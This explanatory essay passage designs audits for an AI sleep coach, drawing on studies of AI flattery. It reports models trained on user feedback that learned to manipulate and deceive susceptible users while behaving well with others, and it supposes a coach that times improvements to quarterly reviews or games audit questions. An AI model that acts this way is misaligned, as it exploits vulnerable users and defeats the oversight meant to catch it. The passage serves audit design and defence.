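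Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found about 38,000 conversations, in a sample of 1 million, in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was flattering in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Counting flattering replies therefore helps find faults but can't measure their effect on people.

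Training on user approval can produce behaviour worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to earn better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13% chance of finding no susceptible users. The study didn't examine how people's standards change over months, but it shows why an audit needs to examine small groups of users as well as averages.

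OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the same weakness in a released product. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small user test had gone well. The company began withdrawing the update within days, too soon to learn much about adaptation, but the case is evidence that user approval can mislead from the start.

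### Six checks and their false alarms

No single measurement can distinguish the three versions of the sleep coach. The company could combine six checks, though each can raise a false alarm.

| Check | What it can detect | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A group without the system | Changes the system caused, including ones nobody complains about | People who wanted the product feel worse because they didn't get it |
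| Fresh raters | Long-term users whose standards have moved | Outsiders don't know why a blunt or brief reply suited that user |
| A withdrawal period | A need the system created, or a benefit that ends when people stop | People miss good things too |
| Remembered satisfaction | Ratings that changed because people use the scale differently | Poor memory, or a belief that things must have improved |
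| Separate liking and wanting scores | A growing urge to use something people enjoy less | Novelty wears off while a healthy attachment grows |
| Objective conditions | Contentment with a worse state | The user knowingly chose the trade, or the device is wrong |

**A group without the system.** The comparison group should answer the same questions on the same days as the coach's users, because keeping a sleep diary may itself change how people sleep. Any disappointment at having to wait should show in the group's mood during the first weeks and then fade. The company could also ask what other help its members are using. If many of them use a rival app, the study will measure the coach's advantage over that app rather than its full effect.

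People who have never used the coach can rate saved conversations, with the users' permission and without their names. If people who have used the coach for a year rate their own conversations 8 on average and newcomers rate the same ones 5, the users may have come to accept poor advice. If the newcomers give 9 and the users 7, the users have probably got used to good advice. Newcomers may also rate differently because they lack context, so the company can give some of them a summary of the user's history and see whether the difference shrinks.

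Fresh raters can still be swayed by flattery. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles of AI without labels, and 55% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Fresh raters should therefore also answer questions about the coach's conduct, such as whether it gave accurate information about sleep.

The company could test the coach with a withdrawal period. It would ask for volunteers, exclude anyone who might be at risk without the coach, and randomly choose half of the rest to stop using it for four weeks. If their sleep holds up, the coach has taught them something that lasts. If their sleep gets worse and stays worse, they are losing a real benefit, as people do without their glasses. If they crave the evening chat for a week but sleep as well as before, the craving was probably a habit. If several of them finally make an appointment with a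 doctor, the coach may have been keeping them content with bad sleep.

Complaints alone don't reliably show which of these has happened. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained both when ChatGPT was too flattering and when it later became colder. The company should measure sleep and mood in the fourth week as well as the first, because breaking any routine can be unpleasant for a few days.

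Asking users to recall how rested they felt at sign-up helps separate a real change from stricter ratings. But the coach talks to them every evening and can shape what they remember. If it keeps congratulating them on their progress, they may remember their earlier sleep as worse than it was. Comparing their answers with the comparison group's can reveal this, because that group answers the same question without having heard the coach's praise.

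An auditor could ask the coach's users to rate, after a conversation, how much they enjoyed it (liking) and how much they want another one tomorrow (wanting). Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also fades in good long-term relationships while attachment deepens, so falling liking and rising wanting don't establish harm on their own. They were more concerned because people also felt less understood over time and their health didn't improve. An auditor should look for similar evidence before calling an attachment unhealthy.

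This check also needs more people than the others. The company would need at least 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the British trial (25% versus 21%), and the sleep coach's comparison group has only 400.

Measures of objective conditions, such as hours of sleep, can reveal a loss that users no longer notice, but they can't show that nothing is wrong. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, counting hours spent with friends would have missed participants' lower satisfaction with those friends. When conditions get worse but ratings don't, the company still has to ask users whether they chose the change.

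### Putting the results together

The company should start by comparing sleep and mood in the two groups, because the other checks mainly help explain why the groups do or don't differ. Suppose users sleep 0.3 hours less than the comparison group but are more satisfied with their sleep. If fresh raters also find that the coach often told people not to worry about short nights, entrenchment is the likely explanation. If they find no such advice, the company should first check whether the wristbands work and whether the users who left were the ones who slept best.

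Suppose instead that sleep is the same in both groups and users' satisfaction jumps every three months. The jumps might follow new features, or they might come just before the company's quarterly review because the system has learned to save improvements for it. Surveying users on random dates makes saving improvements less effective. The company can also give a new feature to a random half of users and follow both halves for several months. If satisfaction rises by a point among users with the feature but returns to its earlier level after six weeks, with no change in sleep, the feature was probably only a novelty. One such feature is harmless, but a coach that depends on a stream of them is exploiting adaptation.

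Averages can hide both problems, so the company should also report results separately for groups it named in advance, such as people who were lonely or depressed at sign-up. It should have someone read conversations from the users whose sleep got worse.

If the company uses the results of these checks to choose between versions of the coach, it will select for versions that do well on the checks. For example, a coach could score well on the question about wanting by telling users that they don't really need the coach. The independent panel that controls the coach's specification could guard against this by keeping some questions and survey dates secret from the developers and changing them every year. It should keep a few questions the same, though, so that it can compare one year's users with the next.
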